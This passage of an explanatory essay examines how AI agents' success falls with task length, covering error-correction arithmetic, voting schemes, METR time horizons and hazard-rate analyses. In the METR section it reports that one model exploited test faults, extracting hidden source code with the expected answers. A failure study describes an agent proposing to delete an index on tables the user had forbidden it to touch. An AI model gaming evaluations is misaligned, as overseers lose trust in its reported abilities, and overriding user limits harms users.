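n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives the length it completes nine times in ten.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

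The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to anything that works in steps, including people. A surveyor who made one lasting error in every thousand measurements would have slightly less than an even chance of getting 700 in a row right. People finish much longer projects because they check their work, and the calculation leaves out checking.

Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right, and catches and undoes nine errors in ten. The chance of a lasting error is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step, so the system can complete about 690 steps half the time instead of 69. Repeating the undone steps adds less than 1% to the work. In general, if a system makes errors at a rate e and corrects a share c of them,

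n ≈ 0.69 / (e × (1 − c)).

A system can therefore handle tasks ten times as long either by making a tenth as many errors or by leaving a tenth as many uncorrected. The formula implies a maximum task length only if something stops the rate of uncorrected errors from falling.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step can hide large gains in the length of task a system can complete, just as small gains per token can hide large gains on whole answers. A system needs a per-step accuracy of 98.9% to reach 64 steps, 99.5% to reach 128, 99.7% to reach 256 and 99.9% to reach 512.

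### Accuracy that falls during the task

LeCun's calculation also assumes that p is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

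When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. The models' accuracy on each new turn fell as the task went on, even when the researchers ignored earlier mistakes in the running total and checked only the latest addition.

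As the conversation grew longer, which can itself confuse a model, it also filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the earlier turns had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. These models made more errors when the earlier turns contained more. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

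Reasoning models were less prone to this, but larger models were not. Versions of Qwen3 that think before answering did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting the earlier turns also helped, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models handled at most six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its result would imply about one error in 9,800 steps.

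Adding numbers is an easy kind of long task, because a model can split the list into parts and add them in any order. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also describe their findings as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers. The results do show that p can depend on how a model works. Models from the same family got worse as their errors accumulated when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned first.

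### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not produce long reasoning before it answers. They changed how they used the model without changing the model itself. They chose Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models collapse at around eight disks. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

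Their system made a separate request for every move. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model had to return the next move and the position after it. The requests left out the long history, which might have confused the model.

For each move, the system collected several answers and accepted the first one to lead every other answer by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of accepting the right answer is

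1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance that all s moves are right is the chance that a single move is right, raised to the power s. With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about (0.01/0.99)⁴ ≈ 0.00000001 per move. Over 1,048,575 moves, the risk of at least one wrong move is about 1%. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for other values.

| Lead required, k | If 99% of answers are right | If 99.9% of answers are right |
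|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

With 99% accuracy, a lead of four takes just over four answers per move on average. About four times the work therefore makes success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise almost certainly fail. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times longer would need only slightly more voting per move.

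The real run used k = 3 and made no errors. The system also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers.

Voting works only if the errors are largely independent. In an early check, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the same 10,000 moves twice, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the model repeated errors on a few moves more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem. If the model had been wrong more often than right on even one move, voting would have made an error on that move more likely. For example, if each answer had a 40% chance of being right, voting until one answer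 led by three would pick the right answer only 23% of the time.

The method also needs someone to divide the task into small steps and describe each one completely. Here the researchers divided the task and supplied the strategy, and a single position contained everything the model needed to know. By their formula, asking a 99%-accurate model for 1,000 moves per request instead of one would make the job about 23,000 times as expensive, because two long answers seldom match exactly. The experiment shows that a component with a steady error rate can complete a very long task. It provides little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to divide, such as choosing which markets a company should enter.

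### METR's time horizon

Most work does not come in countable steps, so METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

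success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows, and h is the 50% time horizon. With h = 2 hours and β = 0.8, a system would succeed at 75% of half-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI is usually several times faster than a person. A set of a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

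Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have been growing faster since 2024. The table implies a doubling every four to five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates shift a little with the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values were within the old margins of error.

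METR's estimates for the strongest models have very wide margins. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 15% to 95%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

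Cheating makes estimates of a model's time horizon less reliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored such attempts, according to The Decoder, and METR considered none of these figures reliable.

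On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that METR added much longer tasks, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, taken from The Information, a news site. He adds that models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement.

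The trend is good evidence that the lengths at which current systems fail are temporary, at least for well-specified software work. It shows very little about how well any system would run a company, as in the ten-year business contest. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, or 500 times a working week. That is nine doublings, which would take less than three years at 3.6 months each. But a ten-year strategy isn't a 20,000-hour task in METR's sense. It takes ten years mainly because customers and competitors take time to respond, and no program can score it. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

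### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

A 50% horizon is less useful to someone who needs 99% reliability or wants to know how a system would do on a task ten times longer. The answers in both cases depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant. A system would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it had a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work and a 12.5% chance of completing three. The length it could complete 80% of the time would be

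ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

of its 50% horizon. For 99% reliability, the length would be about one-seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. The fit also suggested that AI systems fail long tasks because these are chains of subtasks and the systems seldom recover from failing one. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implied a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, but noted that averaging people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

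In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve. With the 50% horizon h, it can be written as

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^a).

The hazard is constant if a is 1, appears to fall as the task goes on if a is below 1, and appears to rise if a is above 1. Hamilton's values were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI systems. The table shows how much the value of a matters for a system with a one-hour horizon.

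| Value of a | Length completed 80% of the time | Success rate at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 12 minutes | 5% |
| 0.37 | 3 minutes | 22% |

A lower value is better for very long tasks but worse for short tasks that need high reliability. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the hazard rates of AI systems probably decline as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves cannot support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a system and half are hard, and it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. The hazard is constant within every task. The average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would give 50%, 25%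 and 6%. The average curve seems to show a falling hazard only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

METR's data contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ord mentioned the problem in a 2025 footnote. Zhao formalizes it by proving that, in a standard statistical model, any METR-style curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks with a constant hazard or from tasks with a rising one. The curve rules out only a hazard that falls faster than a certain rate.

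Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In the invented example, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%, the same as the success rate for one attempt at a two-hour task. A constant hazard produces this match whatever the mixture of tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the long task is riskier than the first, so two attempts at the short task are more likely to both succeed than one attempt at the long task is to succeed. If the hazard falls, they are less likely to.

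Zhao applied this test to METR's published results, which include tens of thousands of attempts. He found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data, he found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models. The newer data were less consistent. He found the same evidence for three of the five strong models he could test most carefully, but for none of ten models when he used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

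These results assume that attempts at the same task are independent, that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. The data cannot confirm these assumptions. If longer tasks are instead a harder kind of work, the hazard could appear to rise when it does not. The paper is a new preprint by a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and writing and that he checked the results. The point about mixtures is safe because it follows from well-known statistics, but the evidence for a rising hazard needs confirmation from experiments that run the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

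### What goes wrong in long runs

Success rates don't explain why systems fail, so other researchers have read the records of long runs step by step. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in a controlled way, by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks.

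Performance held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. A constant success rate per step would instead give pⁿ, which falls most steeply at the start. The hazard may have risen, but the added steps may also have been harder than the original ones.

A language model sorted the failures into seven types. Mistakes in carrying out the task, such as bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated errors, made up 72.5%. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. In one database example, a user had told the system never to touch the payments tables, but during a later clean-up it proposed deleting an index on them. The researchers compared the model's labels with one person's on only 40 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is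 perfect agreement, the model and the person scored 0.84, while two people scored 0.61.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems. Their data cannot establish this, because they tested two models from 2025 and did not measure how the failures change with size.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by a wider range of systems on software repairs, terminal commands and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models classified 6,967 mistakes in the software and terminal runs. After its first mistake, a system failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected a problem. When it did detect one, it was usually because of an error message. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software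 and terminal runs, which made those failures hard to see from the outside.

| | Software repairs | Terminal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Errors therefore cluster, whereas pⁿ assumes they are independent. But the table does not prove that one error causes the next. Some runs contain many errors throughout because the task is hard or the model is weak, so a wrong step is partly a sign of such a run. Mixed tasks create the same difficulty for hazard rates. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation because they inserted the errors themselves.

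Whether a system recovered depended heavily on its environment. The software systems overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. If no mistake could be repaired, a 3% risk at each step would let only about 43% of runs succeed at the average length of 28 steps. The terminal systems usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because their environment gave them less help in finding a fix.

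A separate checker can also supply some of the missing correction. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model (four billion parameters) to find the first mistake in a run, then used it to choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. This raised success on one set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2% without changing the systems doing the work, but the gains on software and science tasks were only two or three percentage points.

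### From a failure rate to a limit

Failure rates on long tasks are a good guide to what a particular system can do without supervision. If a company's AI system fails half of its day-long tasks, usually with no visible sign, the company should not let it work unchecked for a month. But the failure rate depends on the instructions, tools and checks as well as the model. GPT-4.1-mini could not have written out a million correct moves in one answer, but a system built from it produced them all.

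A sceptic would have to show that the rate of uncorrected errors cannot fall below some level before treating a failure rate as a limit on every possible system. Unreliable parts are not enough to show this. John von Neumann published a proof in 1956 that a machine can compute reliably even if its components fail at random, as long as they fail independently and not too often, and the machine has enough spare components for correct outputs to outnumber faulty ones.

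A floor on the failure rate is more plausible where errors are shared, or where nobody can detect them in time. If every copy of an AI system misjudges a market in the same way, a vote among the copies will confirm the mistake. If the only way to test a decision is to carry it out, the result may come too late to help. The ten-year contest probably includes some decisions of this kind.

Human leaders have to make those decisions too. Suppose the contest turned on 20 choices that neither firm could test or reverse, and that the machine got 90% of them right while the human leaders got 80%. The machine would get all 20 right 12% of the time, and the human leaders 1% of the time. Without the human figure for comparison, the machine's 12% would look like a severe limit on long-term planning. On average the machine would make two serious mistakes and the human leaders four, and the result would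 depend on how much damage those mistakes did and how well each firm recovered from them.
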